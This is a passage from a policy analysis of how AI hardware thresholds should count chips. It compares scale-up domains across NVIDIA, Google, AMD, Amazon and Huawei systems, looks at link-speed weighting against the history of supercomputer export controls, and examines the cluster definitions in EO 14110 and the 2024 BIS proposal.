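| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | – | – | Announced |
| NVIDIA Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | – | – | Announced |

The 360 petaFLOPS listed for the NVL72 is its dense speed, half of what NVIDIA advertises. AWS doesn't say whether Trainium3's link speed counts one direction or both. Xu gives no number format for Huawei's Atlas 900 A3, but he presents 8-bit arithmetic as a new feature of the next chip, so the 300 petaFLOPS are probably for 16 bits. An NVL72 reaches 180 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, so Huawei's system would be only 1.7 times as fast as the NVIDIA rack, with more than five times as many chips.

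The status column is also less certain for some systems. AMD launched Helios in July 2026, but The Next Web expects only engineering samples in the second half of the year and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still labelled TPU 8t "coming soon" in August 2026.

An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips in one domain, compared with 8 in an H100 server, and about 2,700 times the 8-bit speed. Customers can use both today. A limit on the number of domains someone may own would therefore be almost meaningless. The domain is useful only for deciding which chips to add together.

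### Domains that fill many racks

A single domain in Huawei's Atlas 950 has 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres, according to Xu. He calls this type of system "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines". He says copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so Huawei developed optical links that reach over 200 metres. Of the 160 cabinets, 128 contain AI chips and 32 contain only communications equipment. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports 64 chips in each compute cabinet.

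A duty on every *rack* with more than 70 chips would apply to a single NVL72 but not to any part of an Atlas 950, although the complete Atlas system has 22 times the 8-bit speed of the NVIDIA rack. If the rule treated the domain as the machine, it would cover both systems, and the regulator would count 8,192 chips for the Atlas.

NVIDIA is also moving beyond the single rack. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the NVL576 and NVL1152 as multi-rack systems in which optical links become part of the scale-up network. According to The Decoder, the NVL1152 consists of eight racks of a new type called Kyber, each with 144 GPUs.

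The name "NVL576" has changed meaning. In 2025 it referred to a single Kyber rack, which DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* described as liquid-cooled and drawing about 600 kilowatts. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) confirms that 576 was the number of dies in the rack's 144 packages. NVIDIA now calls that rack the NVL144 and uses NVL576 for a system that spans several racks. If 576 now counts packages, the new NVL576 has four times as many chips as the 2025 version. A 2025 contract or licence that mentions an "NVL576" could now be read as referring to either system.

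### One rack with several tenants

By default, all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 belong to one partition, a group whose members can reach one another over NVLink. An administrator can divide them into smaller partitions, and the hardware then blocks NVLink traffic between partitions. NVIDIA recommends this for customers with strong security requirements.

Suppose a cloud company divides a 72-GPU rack into nine partitions of eight GPUs and rents each to a different customer. If the duty for machines with more than ten chips applies per partition, none of the nine is large enough to trigger it. That is sensible for the customers, because none of them can use more than eight GPUs over NVLink. It makes less sense for the cloud company, which still has all 72 chips and their cables and can restore the single partition with a few commands once its customers have left.

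A rule therefore needs different measures for the owner and the customer. It can use the largest domain that the installed hardware supports for the owner, whatever the current settings, and the rented partition for the customer. A customer who rents several partitions, perhaps under different names, poses another problem, because the ordinary network may still connect those partitions.

### Chips that link only to their neighbours

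Google's TPU pods raise a different question about what "connected" means. In an Ironwood pod, each chip has fast links to six neighbours, two in each of three dimensions. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, forming a 3D torus. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between.

Each passage from one chip to the next is a hop. Because the rows wrap around, the longest route in any dimension is half its length. For a block of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, Gupta and Mugazambi calculate:

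8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

A full Ironwood pod could be arranged as 16 × 24 × 24 chips, for which the same formula gives 32 hops. In an NVL72, data going from one GPU to another never passes through a third.

If the all-to-all test requires a direct link between every two chips, a TPU pod fails it, but so does the NVL72, whose GPUs have cables only to switches. If the test allows routes through switches but not through other chips, the NVL72 rack is one machine and the TPU pod is not, even though the pod has 118 times the 8-bit speed. This would be a strange exemption in a rule about training large models. Gupta and Mugazambi consider the torus highly efficient for the traffic between neighbours that is typical of training large "dense" models, which don't divide their work among experts. Long routes are a bigger handicap for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to reach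 any other.

The shared-memory test gives a clearer answer. In a Hot Chips presentation, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) described the memory of all 9,216 Ironwood chips, 1.77 petabytes in total, as "directly addressable" and shared, so the pod counts as one machine under that test. Counting operating systems instead gives 2,304 machines, because there is one host for every four chips. A links test can also count the pod as one machine if it includes chips that are *transitively connected*, meaning joined directly or through a chain of other machines, with every link fast enough. Each Ironwood link carries 800 Gbit/s one way, so the pod would pass at any required speed up to that.

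Which system counts as the largest depends on this choice. In a September 2025 speech, Xu called the Atlas 900 A3, with 384 chips, the largest system of its kind in the world, but Google's earlier TPU v5p already had 8,960 chips per pod. His claim can be true only if a TPU pod is a different kind of machine.

Customers rarely need a whole pod, so Google rents out smaller groups of chips called slices, starting at four chips. It builds larger slices from blocks of 64 chips connected by optical switches. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy note that as early as TPU v4, Google could assemble a slice from any blocks in the pool. The approach for partitioned racks also works here, so the pod counts as one machine for Google and the slice counts as one machine for its customer.

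### Half-filled racks

NVIDIA's reference design includes a rack with only 36 GPUs, in nine compute trays. It still has nine switch trays, and these have front connectors that the 72-GPU version lacks. Two such racks are separate domains of 36 GPUs unless cables between those connectors join them into one domain of 72. A duty for machines with more than 50 chips would therefore apply only if the racks were joined, and an inspector would have to look at the cables to find out.

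A rack can also be half full because its owner plans to add trays later or has removed some for repair. Counting it as a full NVL72 would include 36 chips that aren't there. Empty slots can't perform operations, so it seems better to count only the chips present and require a new calculation when the owner adds more. The number of empty slots is still useful for predicting how quickly an owner could cross a threshold.

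Whether to count chips that are present but inactive is a harder question. Google's TPU 8i pod consists of 36 groups of eight boards with four chips each, or 1,152 chips, of which at most 1,024 are active. The extra 128 chips should count toward a limit on what someone holds, because they work and the owner could use them elsewhere. But 1,024 is the better figure for a limit on what chips can do together.

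### Is "rack" a more durable unit than "server"?

"Server" was a fairly stable unit for NVIDIA's customers over several product generations. SemiAnalysis lists eight-GPU domains for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and the word still fits the servers that NVIDIA sells alongside its racks. It is already of little use for Amazon's systems. A first-generation Trainium3 UltraServer has four servers with 16 chips each, while the second generation has 36 servers with four chips each. The number of servers rose ninefold, but the number of chips rose only from 64 to 144.

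"Rack" is a less stable unit. Current and announced racks contain 36, 64, 72 or 144 AI chips, and NVIDIA's largest standard rack is due to double from 72 to 144 with Rubin Ultra. More importantly, the rack and the scale-up domain coincide only in some products. They coincide in the single-rack NVL72 and Helios, but not in the two-rack version of the NVL72 or Google's pods, and they will not in the Atlas 950 or NVL576. A law that replaced "server" with "rack" in 2026 would probably need another amendment within a few years.

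Racks are still useful to inspectors, who can count them and check their serial numbers. A rule could require owners to report where their racks are and which chips each one contains. For the threshold itself, it would be safer not to name a server, tray or rack, and instead to specify the minimum connection speed per chip for counting chips together, whether routes through switches and other chips count, and whether the test depends on current settings or on what the hardware allows.

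## Should chips joined by faster links count for more?

Because TPP ignores links, the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack get the same total as 72 identical chips in separate servers. Someone who thinks this underrates the rack could argue as follows:

1. Faster links let the same chips do more useful work.
2. A hardware threshold should track how much useful work the hardware can do.
3. Therefore, chips in a large scale-up domain should count for more than the same chips in small servers.

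American regulators have tried versions of this idea twice, for supercomputers in the 1990s and for AI chips in 2022, and both times they later removed link speed from the formula. Faster links help chips work together on some jobs but barely help on others, depending mainly on how developers divide a model among the chips.

### Dividing a model among chips

Large models don't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers have to split the work. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, describe three ways of doing this:

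- In *data parallelism*, each chip or group of chips has a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text. After each step, the copies exchange their corrections to the model's parameters, called gradients, so that all the copies stay the same.
- In *pipeline parallelism*, each chip has some of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers.
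- In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share every layer. Each calculates a part of the layer's result, and the chips have to combine these parts several times per layer before any of them can continue.

Sharing layers needs the fastest links, and splitting the data needs the least communication. Developers therefore usually share layers inside an H100 server, run the pipeline between servers, and split the data between distant groups of servers.

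A benchmark that Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, describe makes it possible to estimate the difference. They trained a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips held four complete copies of the model, with 32 chips per copy. Within a copy, groups of four chips shared each layer, and eight of these groups formed the pipeline. In each training step, a copy processed 64 samples of 2,048 tokens (words or word-fragments). Each token takes up 12,288 numbers in a layer, at two bytes per number, so one exchange between chips that share a layer involves:

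64 × 2,048 × 12,288 × 2 bytes = 3.2 gigabytes

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each chip works on 12 of them. Sharing a layer takes about four exchanges per step, two while the model processes the text and two while it works out the corrections. The 48 exchanges total 155 gigabytes. With a common method of combining results among four chips, each chip sends 1.5 times that amount, or about 232 gigabytes.

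Splitting the data requires much less communication. Each chip holds one thirty-second of the parameters, about 5.5 billion, so its corrections take up 10.9 gigabytes. Combining them across the four copies requires each chip to send 1.5 times that amount, about 16 gigabytes.

| Type of division | Data sent per chip and step | Time over NVLink (450 GB/s one way) | Time over the network (50 GB/s one way) |
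|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharing layers among four chips | 232 GB | 0.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Splitting data among four copies | 16 GB | 0.04 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The whole step took about eight seconds at the efficiency that Patel and Nishball measured. Sharing layers over the network instead of NVLink could have added about four seconds, or 50%. Splitting the data over the network takes at most a third of a second, and the chips can do part of that work while they are still calculating.

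The same test also shows that a larger domain doesn't always help. It used ordinary servers with eight chips connected by NVLink, but the model trained better when only four of a server's chips shared a layer. Dividing the 12,288 numbers among eight chips would have left each with pieces 1,536 numbers wide, too narrow for the chip to do much arithmetic per byte it moves.

### Training on eight-chip servers

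If small domains held training back, chips should become less efficient as developers connect more servers over the slower network. Patel and Nishball tested this on an NVIDIA cluster where each H100 had a 400 Gbit/s network port. They measured *model FLOPs utilization*, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

| Model | Number of H100s | Utilization at 16 bits | Utilization at 8 bits |
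|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% |

With the smaller Llama model, going from 8 servers to 256 reduced output per chip by about 1.5 percent at 16 bits and about 7 percent at 8 bits. With the larger model, output per chip barely fell between 576 and 2,304 chips. These tests added more copies of the model as the cluster grew, which is the easiest case for a slow network. Each new copy also increases the amount of text processed per training step, and eventually each sample contributes less to training.

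Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter model used 16,000 H100s and reached 41 percent utilization at 16 bits. Utilization fell to 38 percent when the developers trained the model on very long texts, which they had to split across 16 servers. So communication over the network does lower utilization, but the gap between 41 and 54 percent is hard to attribute to it because the software was different too. Software alone can have a larger effect. A year of updates to NVIDIA's programs raised utilization for the GPT-3 model from 34 to 54 percent at 16 bits on the same 128 H100s.

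None of these results shows how the same chips would perform in a domain of 72. Comparing H100 servers with GB200 racks can't show this directly either, because a GB200 chip has 2.53 times the 16-bit speed of an H100. If the rack trained a model 2.5 times as fast per chip, the faster chip could explain the entire gain. Measuring the domain's contribution would require testing the same chip in both arrangements, with the same software and precision.

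Developers' willingness to buy the racks is also weak evidence. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 chip in an NVL72 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. At equal utilization, the GB200's faster arithmetic would more than offset the extra cost, even if the larger domain contributed nothing.

A larger domain can also reduce useful work, because more chips depend on the same connections. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that operators had not completed any large training run on GB200 NVL72 racks. The copper NVLink connections were still unreliable after extensive testing, and the tools for finding faults were poor. All the largest training runs until then had used H100s, H200s or Google's TPUs. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of that year, so the finding applies more to a new product than to large domains in general. It does show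 that eight-chip servers were enough to train the most capable models of the time.

### Serving large models

The case for fast links is stronger when operators run a finished model for customers (*serving* or *inference*). Memory must hold the model's parameters and the working data for every conversation in progress. Chips in one scale-up domain can split both among themselves and still exchange data quickly.

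SemiAnalysis' specifications for the NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 give 186 gigabytes of usable memory per chip, or 13,392 gigabytes for the rack. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so the rack has about 21 times as much in one domain. The chip and the domain both contribute to this difference:

- Each GB200 chip has 2.3 times the memory of an H100.
- The rack's domain has nine times as many chips.

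Suppose an operator wants to serve a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, each stored in a single byte. The parameters take up 1,800 gigabytes. Three H100 servers could hold them with only 120 gigabytes left for all the conversations, and the servers would have to exchange data over the network. One GB200 rack would have about 11,600 gigabytes left. Eight GB200 chips in a traditional server would have only 1,488 gigabytes in total, too little even for the parameters, so in this case the size of the domain matters as well as the chip.

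A training run needs more memory per parameter. According to Patel and Nishball, a model of that size needs up to 10.8 terabytes for its parameters and the optimizer state, the running values that the training program uses to calculate its next corrections. That would take the memory of 135 H100s, or 17 servers, but only 59 of the 72 chips in a GB200 rack. The rack might therefore hold a complete copy of the model, if the intermediate results fit in the remaining memory. The network between racks would then carry only the corrections, which are the easiest part of the traffic to carry.

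Fast links help most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their experts. If the experts are spread over more chips, each chip has fewer experts to read from memory and can collect tokens from more users for each expert. That makes the chips more productive, but they have to exchange data twice in every layer that uses experts, once to deliver the tokens and once to return the results.

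SemiAnalysis' DeepSeek R1 comparison comes closest to separating the effect of the domain from that of the chip, because the rack's chips have only 11 percent more TPP than the B200s in the eight-GPU servers. Adjusting for this difference reduces the 4.4-fold gain to about fourfold, which includes the effects of the larger domain and any differences in software or host computers. This fourfold gain is also the maximum, reached at one response speed.

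So a fair weight for the same rack might be close to one for some training jobs and as high as four for serving certain models.

### Training over slow links

Developers already train single models across groups of machines joined by comparatively slow connections. Patel and Nishball call these groups *islands*. In one of Meta's designs for up to 32,000 GPUs, each of eight islands had a full-speed internal network, but the connections between islands were seven times slower. An unnamed large company trained across several InfiniBand islands over the ordinary Ethernet network that its data centers also used for loading data. Google did much the same whenever a training run was too large for one TPU pod.

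The GPT-3 example suggests why this works. Each chip must send about 16 gigabytes of corrections per eight-second step, an average of 16 Gbit/s. A network seven times slower than 400 Gbit/s would still provide 57 Gbit/s. But the chips that share layers need an average of about 230 Gbit/s, in many short bursts that delay their calculations.

The bandwidth requirement between sites is also modest. If the four copies of the model were in four different buildings, each building would send about 525 gigabytes per step, or an average of 520 Gbit/s. With ten times as many chips working on its copy, a building wouldn't need to send more data per step, but it would finish each step sooner, so the average rate would rise.

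*Low-communication training* reduces the traffic further. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. With an exchange every 100 steps, the average in this example would fall from 520 to about 5 Gbit/s, which an ordinary commercial connection can provide. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of a normal training run, and the developer has to find out by experiment whether the model is as good. Low traffic alone therefore doesn't prove that slow links are an adequate substitute at the largest scale.

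The trend toward mixture-of-experts models works in the other direction. These models have many more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic, so their corrections take up more of the network's capacity. Patel and Nishball warn that a developer who relies on the ordinary Ethernet network may have to make it nearly as fast as the specialised one.

A slow connection changes how developers divide the work more than it changes how much work they can do. Developers have trained very large models with fast links joining only eight chips at a time, and have used ordinary networks to connect the largest groups. A threshold that gave fast links a large weight would assume, despite this evidence, that chips without them contribute little to a training run.

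### How supercomputer controls handled links

Export officials faced the same question before there were AI chips. From 1991 to 2006, the United States rated computers by *composite theoretical performance* (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. When a computer had several processors, the formula counted the fastest in full and added the others at a discount that depended on their links:

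CTP = rating of processor 1 + (discount factor × rating of processor 2) + (discount factor × rating of processor 3) + …

Take a computer with four processors, each rated at 1,000. The regulation had detailed rules for choosing the discount factors, but two invented values are enough to show how the method works:

- With fast links and a factor of 0.75, the computer's rating is 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250.
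- With slow links and a factor of 0.25, it is 1,000 + 3 × 250 = 1,750.
- Plain addition gives 4,000 in both cases.

CTP therefore followed the logic of weighting quite closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for abandoning it. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which had become a standard feature of cheap processors, and so overstated the scientific performance of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. It also underrated *vector* supercomputers, whose processors perform one instruction on a long row of numbers at once. The agency considered these machines especially important for national security. It also found CTP's method of combining processors unnecessarily complicated, with no national security benefit to justify it.

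Link speed was only part of the problem with CTP, which might have failed even if link speed had not been an issue. The Bureau of Industry and Security also considered new formulas that would have included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, and it considered simply counting processors. It said that all of these options raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

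The replacement, *adjusted peak performance* (APP), drops link speed from the formula. It adds up the speeds of all the processors on numbers of at least 64 bits, after multiplying the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of all others by 0.3. These weights reflect how much of their peak speed the two types achieved in practice, so APP was still meant to measure useful work.

The type of connection still determines which processors to add. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says that exporters don't have to combine computers connected by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. Such a cluster gets the rating of its fastest single computer. If the connections are proprietary, high-performance hardware, exporters have to add up all the processors. The guide attributes the exemption for standard networks to past practice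 under CTP, the older formula, so that formula's discounts had not applied to such clusters either.

Two of the guide's examples use processors with identical speeds. The first connects four-processor computers by Ethernet. The second is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer whose own network links each processor to six neighbours, much like a TPU pod.

| System | Calculation | APP, in weighted teraFLOPS |
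|---|---|---:|
| Ethernet cluster, any number of computers | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 | 1.597 |

A Cray with 1,024 processors would be rated 256 times higher than an Ethernet cluster with the same number. Under the control level of 0.75 in force from 2006, a Cray with 481 of these processors was above the limit, while an Ethernet cluster of these computers could not reach it, however large. The agency accepted this because anyone could build a cluster from widely sold parts, and Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It made sense to control the specialised machines that only a few companies could supply.

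The same approach would produce odd results for AI systems. NVLink is proprietary and lets chips share memory, so an exporter would presumably count all 72 chips in a rack together. But racks connected by InfiniBand would not count together, so a data center with 456 of them would get the same rating as a single rack. APP also counts only 64-bit arithmetic, in which the GB300 is far slower than the GB200. With the weight of 0.3, a GB200 rack would rate 864 weighted teraFLOPS and a GB300 rack only 30, although the GB300 is at least as fast in the number formats usually used for AI.

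APP is still used in the computer section of the control list. BIS explained in 2023 that APP measures performance across several chips, while the newer AI entries depend on the performance of a single chip. A company that commented on the rules said the APP limit was 29 and would soon rise to 70. A GB300 rack would be below 70, which shows how quickly a measure can go out of date if its designers fit it to the most important applications of their time.

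### The 600-gigabyte limit

In October 2022, BIS included link speed in its new controls on AI chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the test applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second over all inputs and outputs, counting both directions but excluding data going to and from the chip's volatile memory. Because the test included programmable chips, a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by limiting the transfer rate with a software setting that the customer could change.

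A chip also had to reach a rating of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that the licence requirement applied only to chips that exceeded both limits. The rule's weakness was that a manufacturer could keep the H100's full rating of 15,824, more than three times the performance limit, and stay outside the main category by reducing the transfer rate to 599 gigabytes per second.

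According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a lower category on the control list instead covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. Slowing a fast chip's links therefore did not remove it from that category.

NVIDIA responded to the main limit with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market. They had slower links but kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. The GPT-3 example suggests that such a change might slow training only slightly. In each eight-second step, the chips spend about half a second exchanging data over NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second one way. At 300 gigabytes per second one way, or 600 in both directions, the exchange would take about 0.77 seconds. The step would take roughly 3 percent longer,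 even if the chips did nothing else while they waited. A model that depends more on fast links would slow down more, but the developer could respond by splitting layers among fewer chips.

BIS removed the link test a year later. In its summary of the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had dropped "interconnect bandwidth" because of public comments, technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effects. The rule itself is more specific about what had gone wrong. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside. (One of the agency's replies to commenters in the same document still says that BIS retains the transfer-rate test, but the new limits don't include one.)

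Since the 2023 change, any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 has been in the upper category, whatever the speed of its links. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in that category if its performance density is 5.92 or more. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, that means a die area of 270 square millimetres or less. A second category covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips.

BIS used a density limit rather than a limit on links to stop buyers from combining many weak chips, a tactic that an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds". The limit restricts small, efficient chips so that buyers have to use larger ones with less performance per square millimetre. Manufacturers can still design a chip that meets the limit, but the extra silicon makes it more expensive to produce.

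### Weighting or plain addition

Weighting could still work even though the 600-gigabyte test failed. The 2022 rule used a cut-off, and any cut-off gives manufacturers a reason to design a product just below it. A weight that rose gradually with link speed would have lowered the H800's rating slightly instead of removing it from the main category. The fairest objection is that no one can say how large the weight should be.

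Suppose a regulator adds 10 percent to a chip's rating for each doubling of the domain beyond eight chips. A GB200 NVL72 rack has nine times as many chips as an H100 server, or about 3.2 doublings, so its TPP rises from 2.88 million to 3.79 million. At 20 percent per doubling, it rises to 4.71 million. Under a limit of 12 million, an owner could have four of these racks with no adjustment, three at 10 percent and two at 20 percent. Both percentages are within the range of measured benefits, which runs from almost none in some training jobs to about a factor of four in serving DeepSeek R1.

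According to the guide to APP, a rating for export controls should be easy for exporters to complete, produce one number for each computer, be auditable by officials, and not depend on software. A weight based on domain size conflicts with the last requirement, because an administrator could remove the extra weight by dividing an NVL72 into partitions of eight chips, then restore it by changing the settings back. Separate measures for owners and customers would solve this but give the same chips two ratings.

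Raising the ratings of chips with faster links also conflicts with what a peak rating means. The Bureau of Industry and Security described both CTP and APP as "not to exceed" values, independent of memory and other practical limits. TPP is also a maximum, and faster links only bring a chip closer to it. If a regulator raised a GB200 chip's rating from 40,000 to 52,000, the rating would exceed any speed the chip could reach. A regulator could avoid this by lowering the ratings of chips with slower links instead, as CTP did, but this would reward companies for reducing link speeds on paper. It would also underrate chips in eight-GPU servers, which reached about 54 percent of their peak speed in tests with thousands of chips.

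This suggests that the second step of the argument is too simple. A threshold can track useful work by predicting what a particular owner will achieve, or it can limit what an owner *could* achieve with good software and a suitable job. A prediction has to weight chips for software and reliability as well as for links. A year of software updates raised the output of the same H100s by more than half, but a regulator would hardly want to change the rating of every chip whenever NVIDIA updates its software. A limit on what an owner could achieve needs none of these weights, though it overrates machines that their owners use badly.

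Plain addition is therefore the better choice for thresholds that concern training. The evidence so far suggests that it underrates large domains at most modestly for that purpose, and it gives owners no reason to change their wiring. Regulators concerned with the capacity to *serve* very large models have a better case for considering the domain. Even then, a separate condition, such as the amount of memory the chips in one domain can share, would be easier to check than a weight built into the performance rating. Such a condition would count 13.4 terabytes for a GB200 rack and 0.64 for an H100 server, and no one would have to agree on how to convert terabytes into operations.

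The case for giving chips with faster links more weight in training would be much stronger if tests of the same chips in domains of eight and 72, with equally good software, showed that most models gained a lot from the larger domain. Newer mixture-of-experts models might, since they exchange more data between chips than the dense models in Patel and Nishball's published H100 tests.

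## Clusters defined by the speed of their links

Adding chips together requires a rule for which ones to include. In 2023 and 2024, the US government treated chips as one cluster if fast enough links joined the machines that contained them. Neither version of this definition is binding today, but at least one later proposal uses the same method, with a cutoff of only 25 Gbit/s.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

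Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to define which clusters were large enough to report, and the order supplied a definition to use until then. BIS proposed a new definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

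| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Commerce proposal (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter" | "a set of machines" |
| Links | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Operations per second | "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20" | "a theoretical maximum greater than 10^20" |
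| Purpose | "for training AI" | "for AI training, without sparsity" |

Both the order and the proposal count integer as well as floating-point operations. The proposal set a higher link speed than the order, which fits the law firm Mayer Brown's (2024) description of its threshold as higher. But the proposal also dropped the order's wording about co-location, and this could have brought in clusters that the order left out.

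It is unclear how far the proposal reached beyond one data center. The regulation itself uses the term "data center networking", while BIS's introduction to it uses only "networking". A company might have two sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, joined by a 400 Gbit/s long-distance line. Under the order, the sites would have been two clusters, both too small to report. Under the introduction's wording, they would have been one cluster capable of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. Under the regulation's wording, they would have been one cluster only if a line between two data centers counts as data center networking.

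The order reused almost the same definition for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Cloud companies would have had to report a customer's training run if it needed more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the definition. A customer could therefore have stayed outside the interim test by training the same model on a smaller cluster for longer.

BIS gave no reasons for the changes, which it called "proposed updated collection parameters". It probably excluded sparsity to match its export ratings for chips. A note in the proposal also matched those ratings by counting a multiply-accumulate step as two operations. BIS may have chosen 300 Gbit/s because network ports are commonly sold at speeds of 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s. The new figure would have left out networks with 200 Gbit/s ports but kept those with 400 Gbit/s ports, which the H100 clusters of the time used.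 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

Industry comments were mostly about how often companies would have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked whether a company would have to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter. CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, and SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a letter from a software industry association, asked for a consistent way to measure computing power. Both referred BIS to a method for measuring training runs, and neither mentioned link speed.

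Policy groups disagreed about whether to base thresholds on computing power at all. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called it a poor measure of a model's risk, because a model that needed less computing power could be more dangerous. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) accepted it as an "interim and evolving threshold".

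Chaudhry (2024) addressed the cluster definition in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. He wanted BIS to set up a registry of large collections of AI chips and recommended that it use the order's definition, which includes co-location and a threshold of 100 Gbit/s. He did not discuss the proposed increase to 300 Gbit/s.

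Chaudhry was less sure about the figure of 10^20. Besides performing 10^26 operations in 11 days, a cluster that fast could reach 10^23, the order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, in 1,000 seconds. He suggested that 10^19 might be more appropriate, since a cluster of that speed would need roughly a quarter of a year for 10^26 operations. (The exact figure is 116 days.)

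President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. BIS's proposal never became binding. It relied partly on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, but the revocation removed the instruction that BIS was carrying out.

### The transitive test as a graph

"Transitively connected" means that two machines can belong to the same cluster without a direct link, as long as a chain of fast enough links joins them. One way to apply the test is to draw a graph:

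1. Draw a point for each machine.
2. Draw a line between two points if the link between those machines is faster than the required speed.
3. Start at any point and follow the lines to every point that they lead to. These machines form one group.
4. Repeat this with the remaining points until every machine belongs to a group. A machine with no lines is a group of its own.
5. Add up the speeds of all the chips in each group, and compare each total with 10^20.

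Mathematicians call these groups the connected components of the graph. For example, imagine five machines, A to E, in one building, each capable of 3 × 10^19 operations per second. The links from A to B, from B to C and from D to E run at 400 Gbit/s, and the link from C to D runs at 200 Gbit/s.

| Required link speed | Groups | Total operations per second | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 Gbit/s | A, B, C, D and E | 1.5 × 10^20 | Yes |
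| Over 300 Gbit/s | A, B and C | 9 × 10^19 | No |
| | D and E | 6 × 10^19 | No |

If the minimum link speed is 100 Gbit/s, A and E count as part of the same cluster, even though data between them has to pass through three other machines. If the minimum is 300 Gbit/s, one link is too slow to count, so the owner has nothing to report.

In the transitive test, a link joins two groups of chips completely or not at all, whereas the old supercomputer formula, CTP, counted processors with slower links at a discount. A single 400 Gbit/s cable between two halls with 50,000 chips each turns them into one cluster of 100,000 chips, although each chip's share of the cable is only 0.008 Gbit/s. The cable would be too slow for most ways of training one model across both halls, though perhaps not for low-communication training. BIS wanted companies to report their plans for the next six months, so a plan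 to lay the cable could have triggered a notification.

The chain can also pass through machines that have no AI chips. If two training clusters load their data from the same storage server over 400 Gbit/s links, they are one cluster, provided that the server counts as a machine. The hardware can work together even if its owner never uses it that way. The unnamed company that trained a model across several InfiniBand islands did so over this kind of network.

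### Trays, racks and "data center networking"

Neither text defines "machine" or "data center networking". In an NVL72, the machine could be a tray or the whole rack, and it is debatable whether NVLink is data center networking or just part of the machine. With 600 GB200 racks on a typical network, none of this affects the total:

| Reading | Points in the graph | Links that join them | Total at 16 bits |
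|---|---:|---|---:|
| A tray is a machine, and NVLink counts | 10,800 | NVLink and the network between racks | 1.08 × 10^20 |
| A tray is a machine, and NVLink doesn't count | 10,800 | The network | 1.08 × 10^20 |
| A rack is a machine | 600 | The network | 1.08 × 10^20 |

The totals agree because each GB200 chip has its own 400 Gbit/s port to the scale-out network. A tray can therefore reach every other tray in the data center, including those in its own rack, without using NVLink.

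The readings give different results if the racks have no fast scale-out network. A company that only serves models might choose a slow network, since each copy of a model can fit in a single rack. Each rack is then one group of 72 chips if NVLink counts or if the rack is the machine, and 18 groups of four otherwise. Neither grouping reaches a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, because a whole GB200 rack performs only 1.8 × 10^17 at 16 bits, less than 0.2 percent of the threshold. All 600 racks together would exceed it, but they would not be counted together under any reading.

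For NVL72 racks, the definition of "machine" makes little difference at this scale. It matters more when a threshold is close to the size of a single domain, or when someone has to measure link speed per machine.

### How many chips reach 10^20

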